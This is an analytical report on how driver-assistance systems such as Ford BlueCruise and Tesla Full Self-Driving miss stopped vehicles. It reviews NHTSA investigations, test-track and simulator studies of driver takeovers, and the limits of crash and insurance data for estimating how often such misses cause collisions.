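By then, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford had explained that its cruise control suppresses any response to a reported stationary object when the car approaches it at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more. Ford said this was because its sensors may falsely detect stationary objects at long distances. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph, but both Fords were going faster than that.

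Long distances matter because cruise control normally brakes gently. If it slows by 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 130 metres to stop from 62 mph and about 190 metres from 75 mph. It must therefore classify an object as real while the object is still far away, when errors are more likely. Ford could instead have let the cruise control brake late and hard, but above the threshold Ford left late, hard braking to automatic emergency braking.

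Steady braking from 190 metres would have prevented a crash like the one in San Antonio, where the stopped car was in view for almost 400 metres. But the sensors would have had to recognise an unlit or dimly lit car at that distance in the dark. NHTSA lists poor lighting as a separate limit on the system, so removing the speed threshold might not have been enough.

The problem extends beyond BlueCruise. Ford told NHTSA that about 2.54 million of its cars have some form of combined steering and speed assistance. Most have Lane Centering Assist, a hands-on system that also relies on the adaptive cruise control. NHTSA identified 32 crashes involving these cars and 2,004 reports of problems without a crash. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four other crashes in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or a stationary object in its lane. Two of those four involved Lane Centering Assist,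 so hands-free driving cannot be the whole explanation.

The reports without a crash are particularly useful because they include hazards that the system missed but the driver caught. NHTSA found a trend of complaints that the cruise control failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. Drivers often wrote that they had expected the car to slow and then had to brake hard, or that the car's collision-avoidance function had stepped in. Ford had built in this limit deliberately, but it evidently surprised these drivers. NHTSA doesn't specify how many of the 2,004 reports fit this pattern, so the total is not a count of missed hazards.

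In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (June 2025), NHTSA asked Ford to justify every design choice that restricts braking according to speed or type of hazard. The agency also asked how the car should perform when it approaches a hazard in its lane, and how this depends on factors such as closing speed, darkness, tail lights and the angle of a stopped vehicle. The answers would show which stopped vehicles Ford expects its cars to miss.

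The alleged defect in the Ford case is a failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with something ahead, whereas in the Tesla case it is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Tesla might therefore correct the alleged defect with earlier alerts, even if its cars still lost sight of vehicles in glare. In Ford's case, an alert would help only if it prevented a crash or made it less severe.

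Ford mainly responds that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that Ford has also repeatedly said BlueCruise is not a crash-avoidance system. The cruise control probably did work as designed, since it was intended to ignore the stopped cars. But NHTSA is investigating, among other questions, whether the design itself is reasonable.

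Driver inattention is a weaker defence for a carmaker that could foresee it. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* cites confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 showing that some drivers in Ford's research stopped paying attention to the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford says it improved the displays and alerts before the launch and has found no sign of confusion since.

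Ford also claims that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. As evidence, it cites the distance driven hands-free, which had reached one billion miles by autumn 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. That figure alone does not support the claim, which would require a comparison with similar unassisted drivers on the same highways. The claim also excludes inattentive drivers, who are most at risk when the car misses a hazard.

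No recall or closing decision in the Ford investigation appears to be public.

### Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles

NHTSA had begun investigating a similar pattern in 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars. The investigation and the recall focused on keeping drivers attentive, according to CBT News' *NHTSA opens initial investigation into Ford BlueCruise*.

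This kind of remedy can prevent crashes without improving detection, because an attentive driver can easily see a fire engine with flashing lights from far away, even if the car never detects it. But the remedy works only while the driver keeps watching.

Digital Trends uses the patrol-car crash near Fairfield in October 2026 to argue that the problem has persisted since the recall. The crash is poor evidence of whether the recall worked, because investigators have not confirmed which system, if any, was driving. Even a confirmed case would show only that the recall had not prevented every such crash. To judge whether the recall reduced these crashes, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates before and after the update for drivers who used the system in similar conditions.

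### What the counts leave out

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes with Full Self-Driving uniformly. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting in some periods, so the nine crashes are best read as a minimum. NHTSA had also opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports in August 2025. Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem (NHTSA, 2025).

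Complaints can understate or overstate how often cars miss hazards. Most drivers who brake for a stopped car probably never write to NHTSA, and some may not realise that their own car had missed it. Others may complain when their car would have braked a second later. Publicity can also increase complaints even if the cars behave no differently.

NHTSA has asked Ford for the total mileage driven with BlueCruise on, and Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Those figures would help it compare crash rates between systems, but to estimate the risk in fog, it would also need to know how many of those miles were driven in fog.

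## Experiments with drivers: what people do when no warning comes

To measure what share of drivers catch a hazard that their car has missed, researchers can stage the miss and record every driver who encounters it, including those who avoid a crash. They cannot get this share from crash files and complaints. Few researchers have staged such misses, because most experiments on taking over from automation begin with a takeover request.

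*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical simulator experiment, run at Delft University of Technology. Participants worked on a memory task while the car drove. When the car was seven seconds from a collision ahead, it issued a takeover request, and the participants had to drop the task and take control. Each participant did this nine times. Because of the request, they did not have to notice the problem themselves. A driver whose car has missed a stopped van gets no such request, and must notice the van and realise that the car will not brake for it.

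Much of what researchers know about takeovers concerns the car's request for the driver to take control. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a meta-analysis of 129 studies, which found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device, and when the request combined a visual signal with sound or vibration. The finding about devices probably applies to missed hazards too, but improving the signal doesn't help if the car never issues a request.

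### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

The main evidence on missed hazards comes from three test-track experiments with a total of 106 drivers, reported by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In each experiment, after 30 minutes of reliable automation, a lead car swerved aside and revealed an obstacle that the automation ignored. In the second and third experiments, held near Gothenburg, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the stationary car or garbage bag while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

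These drivers got reminders to look ahead, which escalated to a sound or a red icon if ignored. The researchers had also explained the limits of the automation, in written instructions to 16 of the 76 drivers and in classroom training to the other 60. The training gave potholes and objects in the lane as examples of things the driver had to handle.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The reminders and instructions may also have prevented some crashes, but the 76 drivers included no comparison group without them, so the number is unknown.

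Pipkorn and colleagues later reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. About a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

The drivers hit the car about as often as the garbage bag (8 of 30 against 13 of 46), so the fact that a driver might reasonably choose to run over a bag cannot fully explain the collisions. However, the car was a balloon, and some drivers may have realised that hitting it would do little harm.

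Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected and what the automation did. The drivers saw the object, assumed the car would deal with it, and waited. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them before the drive that it might not.

Pipkorn and colleagues also compared drivers according to how much they said they had trusted the automation to handle the object:

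| Median time before reaching the object | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on the wheel, for drivers who began with them off | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, so they differed mainly in how long they waited before acting. The high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later, and a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time. All 21 crashes happened in the high-trust group, where 46% of drivers crashed.

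The trust ratings may be biased because the drivers gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit a balloon car might well explain why he did nothing by saying that he trusted the automation.

Attention earlier in the drive also mattered. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had paid little attention to the road ahead during the 30 minutes before the object appeared. A monitor that measured attention over the whole drive might therefore have identified some of them in advance, whereas one that checked only the last two seconds would have rated nearly everyone as attentive.

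### Why a driver might wait too long

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the delay, based on how an obstacle's image grows on the driver's retina. An obstacle of width *w* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *w*/*d*, and when the car approaches at speed *v*, this angle grows at a rate of about

*w*·*v*/*d*²

Halving the distance to a car makes its image grow four times as fast. At 70 km/h, the image of a car 1.8 metres wide grows by about 0.6 degrees per second at 60 metres, 2.2 at 30 metres and 8.9 at 15 metres. By 15 metres, the driver can no longer stop in time and can only try to steer around the car.

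According to this account, people act when the image grows faster than they expect. Drivers in full control expect to have to brake, so they respond to slow growth. Drivers who expect the automation to brake tolerate faster growth, because a working system would soon stop it. Pipkorn and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), who made adaptive cruise control fail silently behind a braking car. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic.

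The theory does not explain why 25 of the 46 drivers with high trust avoided the object. Those 25 seemed to show surprise earlier than the 21 who crashed, although the difference was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. Some trusting drivers may have kept track of the distance ahead while others watched the scene only in a general way.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference to the crash rate. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold it, 9 crashed (30%), and of the 46 who did not have to, 12 crashed (26%). With so few drivers, the results are compatible with anything from a 17-percentage-point reduction in the crash rate to a 25-point increase. Holding the wheel may help in other situations, such as when the car suddenly steers the wrong way, and it makes using a phone harder.

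A timely takeover request might have prevented many of the crashes. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes another track experiment, in which the automation needed no supervision but issued a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. All the drivers took control and none crashed. The two experiments differed in more than the request, so the comparison is only suggestive. The result is also of little help with missed hazards, because the automation issues no request for a hazard it misses.

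### When the car drifts instead

In most of the other experiments without a warning, the steering fails and the car drifts, which gives the driver a physical cue that a missed hazard does not.

In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) deliberately made the car's drift hard to notice. Thirty drivers used Level 2 automation at 70 mph in the University of Leeds simulator. Twelve times for each driver, the automation switched off and turned the steering wheel by 0.2 degrees. A small status display changed, but no alert sounded. In one drive, the drivers had to read words from signs beside the road, which kept them looking ahead. In the other, they also had to find upward-pointing arrows on a touchscreen.

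The drivers eventually responded to all the failures, but with the touchscreen task they took longer and left their lane more often. Responding late was acceptable only because a slow drift on a wide motorway leaves time to recover, whereas a driver approaching a stopped van must respond before reaching it. The researchers had also told the participants that the automation would fail, but that they didn't need to look out for it.

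Mole and colleagues varied the severity of the drift much more systematically. In 15-second trials, drivers supervised the automation around a bend and pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. In some trials they also listened for target letters in a stream of spoken letters, a task that occupied their minds but not their eyes. Drivers' response times were longer and more variable when the drift was gentler. Mole and colleagues used these results to build a statistical model of drivers' responses, which predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

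The variation matters because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers have 2.3 seconds to respond and take 1.5 seconds on average. If response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, about 2% of drivers respond too late. If the standard deviation is 0.8 seconds, about 16% do, even though the average is the same. Reporting only the average could hide this difference.

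Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, directly compared failures with and without an alert in a simulator, using two driving scenarios and two levels of urgency. Without an alert, drivers took over only slightly later on average. But they then came closer to a collision and manoeuvred more harshly, and Alambeigi and McDonald judged both effects large enough to matter for safety. The urgency of the situation had a greater effect than the alert.

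A small delay can have a large effect because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. A driver travelling at 120 km/h who brakes 0.3 seconds too late to stop before an obstacle covers an extra 10 metres before braking. If the car decelerates at 7 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h.

### Drivers who watch and drivers who read

In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, BMW researchers Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive hands-free on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, mostly at 65 to 70 mph. Eight regularly used Level 2 systems and the other twelve had never used one. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the right shoulder, first with an urgent takeover request and then with no warning.

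Two videos were missing. In the other 18, every driver steered back, with reaction times between about 0.4 and 1.4 seconds across the two drifts. Drivers reacted more slowly without the warning. The order of the drifts probably does not explain this, since practice should have made drivers faster the second time. Several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and some drivers steered so strongly that the safety driver helped stabilise the car.

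These results are good, but they apply only to attentive drivers. The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was watching the road and no other vehicles were close by. This precaution was sensible, but it excluded the distracted drivers who appear in most crash investigations.

The interviews afterwards were more worrying, because eight of the 18 drivers thought the system was responsible for the driving, and four believed it would always warn them early if they had to intervene. Yet they all corrected the drift quickly, whereas in Gothenburg misplaced expectations were associated with crashing. This is probably because drivers can see that a drifting car is doing something wrong, so they have no reason to wait for it to act. A car approaching a stopped vehicle seems to be driving normally until the moment it should have braked.

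Even a visible drift does not help a driver who is reading. The German vehicle inspection company DEKRA and the Technical University of Dresden tested simulated Level 3 driving with 49 people on a closed track. According to DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), participants answered e-mails, read a book or did something else of their choice, as Level 3 allows. They first received a takeover request, which was either a false alarm or came with a message about a sensor malfunction. Some minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning.

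Nobody took over in time. Six people reacted a little late, when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane, and barely kept it from leaving its own lane completely. Another 40 took over too late or did not react at all, and DEKRA does not account for the remaining three. When the car issued a clear request to take over, participants had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, although four people did not try to take control.

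This result casts doubt on SAE International's assumption that a Level 3 user will notice an evident malfunction. In DEKRA's test, a slow drift towards oncoming traffic was not evident enough, and a missed hazard would be even harder to notice.

Some people keep watching the road under Level 3. In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train experienced drivers to become examiners, in the back of a car in traffic jams. Each sat behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the view ahead, while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system. The assessors took control 43 times without a takeover request, often to prevent a conflict or keep traffic flowing.

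The participants' vigilance is weak evidence of how ordinary users would behave. The researchers had asked them to monitor the system and say aloud what they were thinking, and as driving assessors they were used to watching traffic. Some experimenters also let situations get worse, for instance by allowing a large gap to open up ahead, which prompted more takeovers. The experiment suggests that drivers could catch some missed hazards at Level 3 if they kept watching, although Level 3 is designed so that they don't have to watch.

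### Showing the driver what the car has detected

A car cannot warn the driver about an object that is missing from its list, but it can display the list. A driver who sees a van on the road but not on the display then has evidence that the car will not brake for it. In principle, this addresses the problem in Gothenburg, where drivers saw the object and assumed that the car had detected it too.

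Drivers of some cars already have such a display. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes users of a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. One approached a level crossing where the screen showed the passing train as a line of trucks. The trucks then vanished from the screen, the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked. Another driver took over because of an object in the road that apparently wasn't on the screen, but only after their fiancé pointed it out. If an object is missing from the display, the display can't help a driver who hasn't noticed that object on the road.

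Wang and colleagues tested this idea in a simulator with 48 drivers. They projected the information onto the driver's view of the road. One group saw boxes around the objects that the car had detected, another saw the path the car planned to take, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Each driver encountered six hazards that the car failed to handle, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and a construction zone. No alert sounded during these failures, and the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both.

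Overall, drivers took over in about 85% of the events. None of the displays had a clear direct effect on whether they did so. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher than those who saw nothing extra, on a scale that runs to 7. They also reported better awareness than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path, possibly because the combination was too cluttered.

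Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the displays helped indirectly, by improving drivers' awareness, which predicted successful takeovers. The statistics are also consistent with successful takeovers leading drivers to rate their awareness higher, because drivers gave their ratings after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

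The experiment found no direct effect of the display, but it could have missed one because each group had only 12 drivers. The researchers calculated that they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They counted a takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way down. The simulator then paused, so they could not tell whether the driver would have avoided the pedestrian.

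Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the system more, whether or not they also saw the boxes, but they did not clearly take over more often. In Gothenburg, high trust was associated with late steering. A display that makes drivers more confident but no better at catching the hazards the system misses could do harm.

Darkness had a much clearer effect than any display. At night, drivers took over less often, and when they did, they had about 0.6 seconds less to spare. Wang and colleagues explain this by suggesting that drivers were more vigilant at night and reported higher awareness, but by their own figures, awareness was slightly lower at night than by day.

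### Feeling the steering disagree

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) changed how drivers steer rather than what they see. They put 24 people in a simulator with a virtual reality headset. The car overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road at 50 km/h, and once in each automated run it steered towards a motorcyclist, as if it had not detected him. Participants could not brake, so they had to steer away.

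The researchers compared shared control with traded control. Under shared control, the driver and the automation both steer all the time, and each can sense the other's force on the wheel. Under traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver pushes hard enough, then stops steering completely. It gradually takes over again once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second.

Drivers reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, but part of this difference may come from how George and colleagues measured the response. Under shared control, they used the moment when driver and automation began to push against each other, and under traded control, the moment when the driver gained authority. The smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist, which this difference in measurement does not affect, was also modestly longer under shared control.

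Shared control might therefore help when a missed object leads the car to steer into danger, but it would probably help less with a stopped van straight ahead. The automation would keep the wheel steady, so the driver would feel nothing unusual until he tried to steer around the van, and the automation might then resist him. Participants in the experiment complained about such resistance. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because their participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the university's student and research community.

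### How much drivers expected

Many of these experiments made failures far more common than they are on the road, and drivers respond better when they can anticipate a failure. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations where the automation would fail. The drivers put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner at these failures than at ones they could not predict, such as those caused by a mechanical fault.

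The participants in the steering and display experiments had similar advantages. George and colleagues told their drivers that the system might cause collisions and that they had to intervene. Wang and colleagues gave theirs a practice failure. After the third or fourth failure within half an hour, most people would presumably watch the car more closely. DEKRA found that the share of time participants spent watching the traffic and the car's controls rose from 35% to about 44% after a false alarm, and to 54% after the drift.

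| Experiment | Setting | Failure without a warning | Times each driver met it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | Test track, Level 2 | Stationary car or garbage bag in the lane | Once | 21 of 76 drivers crashed |
| DEKRA | Test track, Level 3 | Slow drift into the oncoming lane | Once, after a takeover request | Nobody took over in time |
| Witt and colleagues | Highway, Level 2 | Drift towards the shoulder | Once, after a drift with a warning | All 18 drivers on video steered back |
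| Louw and colleagues | Simulator, Level 2 | Automation switches off, slight drift | 12 times | All drivers responded eventually |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulator, Level 2 | Hazard not detected, or planned path runs into it | Six times, after practice | Drivers took over in about 85% of events |
| George and colleagues | Simulator, Level 2 | Car steers towards a motorcyclist | Eight times | Faster reactions under shared control |

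Simulators are the best place to compare designs because researchers can repeat the same failure and change only the display or the steering. They can also make the failures realistic. For *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, researchers drove cars with Volkswagen's and Tesla's assistance systems along a winding country road, recorded their paths and warnings, and programmed the simulator to reproduce them. But simulators can't put drivers in real danger, and drivers may behave differently in them. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite evidence that people respond to takeover requests faster on the road than in simulators.

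A test track adds the motion of a real car and lets researchers surprise each driver once. A driver who has already encountered the garbage bag can't be surprised by it again, so researchers need a new participant for every observation.

Real traffic is the most realistic setting, but researchers cannot responsibly let an unsuspecting driver approach a stopped car at 120 km/h. Witt and colleagues could test a drift in real traffic only by choosing safe moments. The most important combination, a distracted driver and an undetected vehicle on a fast road, is therefore also the most dangerous to stage.

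The 28% from Gothenburg therefore doesn't estimate how often drivers crash when their own car misses something. Owners get less training than the participants did, and they may drive for months without a failure, which probably dulls their attention further. But a real car with people inside gives a driver a stronger reason to act than a balloon does. The Gothenburg drivers travelled at no more than 70 km/h and could glimpse the object 11 seconds ahead, an advantage a driver following a truck on a motorway would rarely have.

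## Fleet records: how often missed hazards lead to crashes

Experiments can show how drivers respond to a staged miss, but estimating how often misses cause crashes on real roads requires records from whole fleets. The main public records in the United States list crashes, usually without showing what the car had detected, so none of them gives a direct count of missed hazards.

Because attentive drivers brake in time for some of the hazards that their cars miss, the number of crashes depends on two things:

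crashes per mile = misses per mile × share of misses that end in a crash

One crash every 10 million miles could mean that the car misses a hazard every 100,000 miles and drivers prevent a crash in 99% of those cases. It could also mean that the car misses one every million miles and drivers prevent a crash in 90% of them. The crash records would be the same, but without a driver, the car that misses more often would crash ten times as often.

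| Record | Misses that the driver rescues | Misses that end in a crash | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' crash reports to NHTSA | No | If the crash is serious enough and the carmaker learns of it | No |
| Companies' own crash rates | No | Yes, mixed with crashes from other causes | Yes |
| Insurance research on crash rates | No | Yes, mixed with crashes from other causes | Covers all driving, with the automation on or off |
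| Drivers' complaints to NHTSA | Some | Some | No |

### What carmakers must report

Since July 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. According to the NTSB, the order applies to Level 2 systems if they were in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Separate rules cover Levels 3 to 5.

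NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It extended carmakers' deadline for reporting deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users from one day to five, the deadline that already applied to other reportable crashes. The law firm summary *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, from Sidley, says the amendment significantly eases some of the reporting duties but keeps the order's basic structure. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned a rule to make it permanent, according to Mondaq. Crash data continued to appear after April 2026.

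These reports can reveal a pattern that no single crash would. They prompted NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, which now lists nine crashes. But a report may not show whether the car failed to detect the object it hit, and some reportable crashes don't involve a missed hazard, such as when another driver rear-ends the car.

### Why one carmaker has most of the crashes

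Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of all those reported. Of the other carmakers, one reported 99 crashes, another 60, and the remaining 17 no more than 31 each. The NTSB doubts that differences in the systems alone could explain the gap, since more than half of new cars from nine other major carmakers could steer and control their speed at the same time by the 2023 model year.

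The carmakers differ in how they learn of crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data that the cars sent automatically. Ford learned of at most two of its 35 reported crashes that way, because its cars do not notify the company when an airbag fires. Ford relies mostly on drivers to report crashes.

Without the automatic data, Tesla would have had about 415 reports, close to the roughly 430 from all other carmakers combined. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because Tesla would have learned of some of the crashes in that data in other ways. Still, it suggests that much of the gap comes from better reporting by Tesla. The NTSB concludes that Level 2 crashes are probably under-reported overall.

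The counts have since grown quickly. AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* (2026) puts Tesla's total at 3,763 by mid-2026, with 1,043 crashes in 2025 and 826 in the first half of 2026. These figures imply about 500 more crashes through the end of 2025 than the NTSB counted. The difference might come from late reports or from how duplicates were handled, since NHTSA warns that several entities may report the same crash.

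Neither total can be turned into a rate, because the order does not require carmakers to report how far people drive with the automation on. As AutoGuide notes, crashes can rise while the rate per mile falls if people use the system more. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployment in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier, and argues that crashes rose faster than miles. But Tesla's own figures show that the distance between serious crashes increased during 2026. The two sources count different crashes, so they don't establish whether the rate rose or fell.

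### Tesla's miles between crashes

Tesla publishes a collision rate for Full Self-Driving. Its October 2026 update, reported in Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, covers 9.48 billion miles in North America over twelve months. Tesla counted 1,579 major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed.

| Driving | Miles per major collision | Full Self-Driving's advantage |
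|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving, with a driver supervising | 6,006,200 | |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times |
| Tesla driven manually, from before 2014, without those features | 845,915 | 7.1 times |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 660,164 | 9.1 times |

The advantage falls from ninefold to threefold when the comparison is with other Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar features. Tesla calls this comparison "the most direct and statistically valid". The US average includes many old cars, and Tesla estimates it from crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Many of these crashes set off no airbag, so the average driver's record looks worse than it would under the definition Tesla uses for its own cars.

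Some of the remaining advantage comes from where people use the system. In Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data supporting its application for European approval, 63% of Full Self-Driving miles in North America were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. Highways have fewer crashes per mile. The dataset gives major collisions per million miles by road type for January to October 2025:

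| Road type | Full Self-Driving | Manual, with active safety | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 1.8 times |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 3.2 times |
| Urban collector (busy local road) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 2.0 times |
| Local access road | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.7 times |
| All roads | 0.200 | 0.507 | 2.5 times |

If the manual drivers had driven the same mix of roads as Full Self-Driving, they would have had about 0.394 major collisions per million miles, and Full Self-Driving's overall advantage would have been 2.0 times instead of 2.5. On highways, where missing a stopped vehicle is most dangerous, the advantage is 1.8 times. The highway collision rate also did not improve between 2024 and 2025. The rates on the other road types fell by about 40%, but only the fall on urban collectors was clearly larger than chance would explain.

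Tesla cannot adjust these figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. It describes the results as associations, not as proof that the system prevents crashes. The Full Self-Driving figures also come only from cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual figures apparently include older cars.

In a related objection, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that drivers probably use the system on easier miles, since conditions such as low sun can make it switch off. The driver then has to cover the dangerous stretch manually, and a crash there may count against manual driving. Koopman concludes that readers can learn nothing useful from Tesla's November 2025 report about whether the system is safe. That seems too strong for the comparison by road type, which rules out at least one alternative explanation, but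 the adjusted advantage could still shrink much further.

Koopman also criticises Tesla for counting a crash against the system only if it was active in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. The shorter window probably matters less for missed hazards than for other crashes. At 120 km/h a car covers 167 metres in five seconds, so a driver who takes over too late to avoid a stopped van will usually hit it within that time, and Tesla will count the crash.

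Koopman's point about severe crashes is more relevant here, because a violent impact can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. He knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Crashes into stationary vehicles at full highway speed are the kind that could be missing from Tesla's data for this reason.

### What the driver's rescues hide

Tesla's crash rate describes a car and a supervising driver together, so it can stay low even if the car misses hazards fairly often. At the invented rate used earlier, one stopped vehicle per 50,000 km, a Tesla on Full Self-Driving would meet about 190 stopped vehicles for every major collision of any kind. If it missed one in ten, drivers would have to intervene in at least 18 of the 19 misses to prevent a major collision. Nobody has published the real numbers, but a miss rate of one in ten could fit Tesla's crash rate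 as long as most drivers were watching.

Tesla also reports that automatic emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often per mile on Full Self-Driving than in manual driving. Smoother driving with longer following distances could explain this, and would be a benefit. But emergency braking may miss the same hazards as the driving system, so fewer activations are not evidence that the system misses fewer hazards.

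Cars without a driver would be a better test. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune calculates that this is about four times the average driver's rate of minor collisions, based on Tesla's figures, and eight times the average American's crash rate, based on NHTSA's figures. Both multiples are doubtful because the 14 crashes may include bumps too gentle to count in either comparison. The early robotaxis also carried safety drivers, who may have prevented other crashes.

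Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports Tesla's September 2026 announcement that its robotaxis had driven one million miles unsupervised. Tesla had described the first 380,000 of those miles as free of notable incidents. That is weak evidence of safety, because even a fleet with major collisions at the US average rate, as Tesla estimates it, would have a 56% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

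Waymo has far more driverless experience, with over 200 million miles by the same date. According to Koopman, the company claimed in 2025 that its cars had 79% fewer crashes with airbag deployment than human drivers. He considers Waymo's human benchmark much more nuanced than Tesla's, though the 79% figure still comes from Waymo.

Waymo's result is stronger evidence about perception than Tesla's because Waymo's cars have no human driver to correct a miss. If they often missed vehicles stopped in their lane, they would presumably hit many of them. But the percentage covers airbag crashes from every cause, so it doesn't show how many involved an object the car failed to detect or respond to. The result also doesn't transfer easily to private Level 2 cars, because Waymo uses lidar and radar as well as cameras and drives only in areas it has chosen.

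### What insurers have found

Insurance researchers can compare cars without relying on carmakers to report their own crashes. In a 2024 study that the NTSB cites, IIHS compared Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After accounting for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, IIHS found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation and concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience feature. Other research has found that collision warning and automatic emergency braking do reduce crashes.

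The study compared cars by whether they had the feature, not by whether the driver was using it, which makes an effect in either direction hard to see. Suppose owners use the automation for 20% of their miles and it cuts crashes on those miles by 40%. Their total crashes would fall by only 8%, which other differences between the cars could easily hide. The systems were also much older than today's, so the result does not refute Tesla's figures, but it does show that carmakers cannot assume a safety benefit.

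More recently, however, Zurich Australia has started offering cheaper premiums to Tesla drivers who use Full Self-Driving, according to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* (2026). In the same week, Tesla reported 40% fewer collisions per kilometre with the system than in manual driving in Australia and New Zealand. The discount may not confirm Tesla's data, although techAU takes it that way. An insurer may offer one to attract customers, or because the people who use the system are careful drivers anyway. Claims per kilometre with the system on and off would be much better evidence.

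### An upper limit, and what would replace it

The records do put an upper limit on how often missed hazards cause major collisions. In Tesla's 2025 data, Full Self-Driving had one major collision from any cause per 8.5 million highway miles. If that count is complete, missed hazards caused major highway collisions less often than that, because some of the crashes must have had other causes. The limit doesn't cover cases where the car missed a hazard and the driver stepped in.

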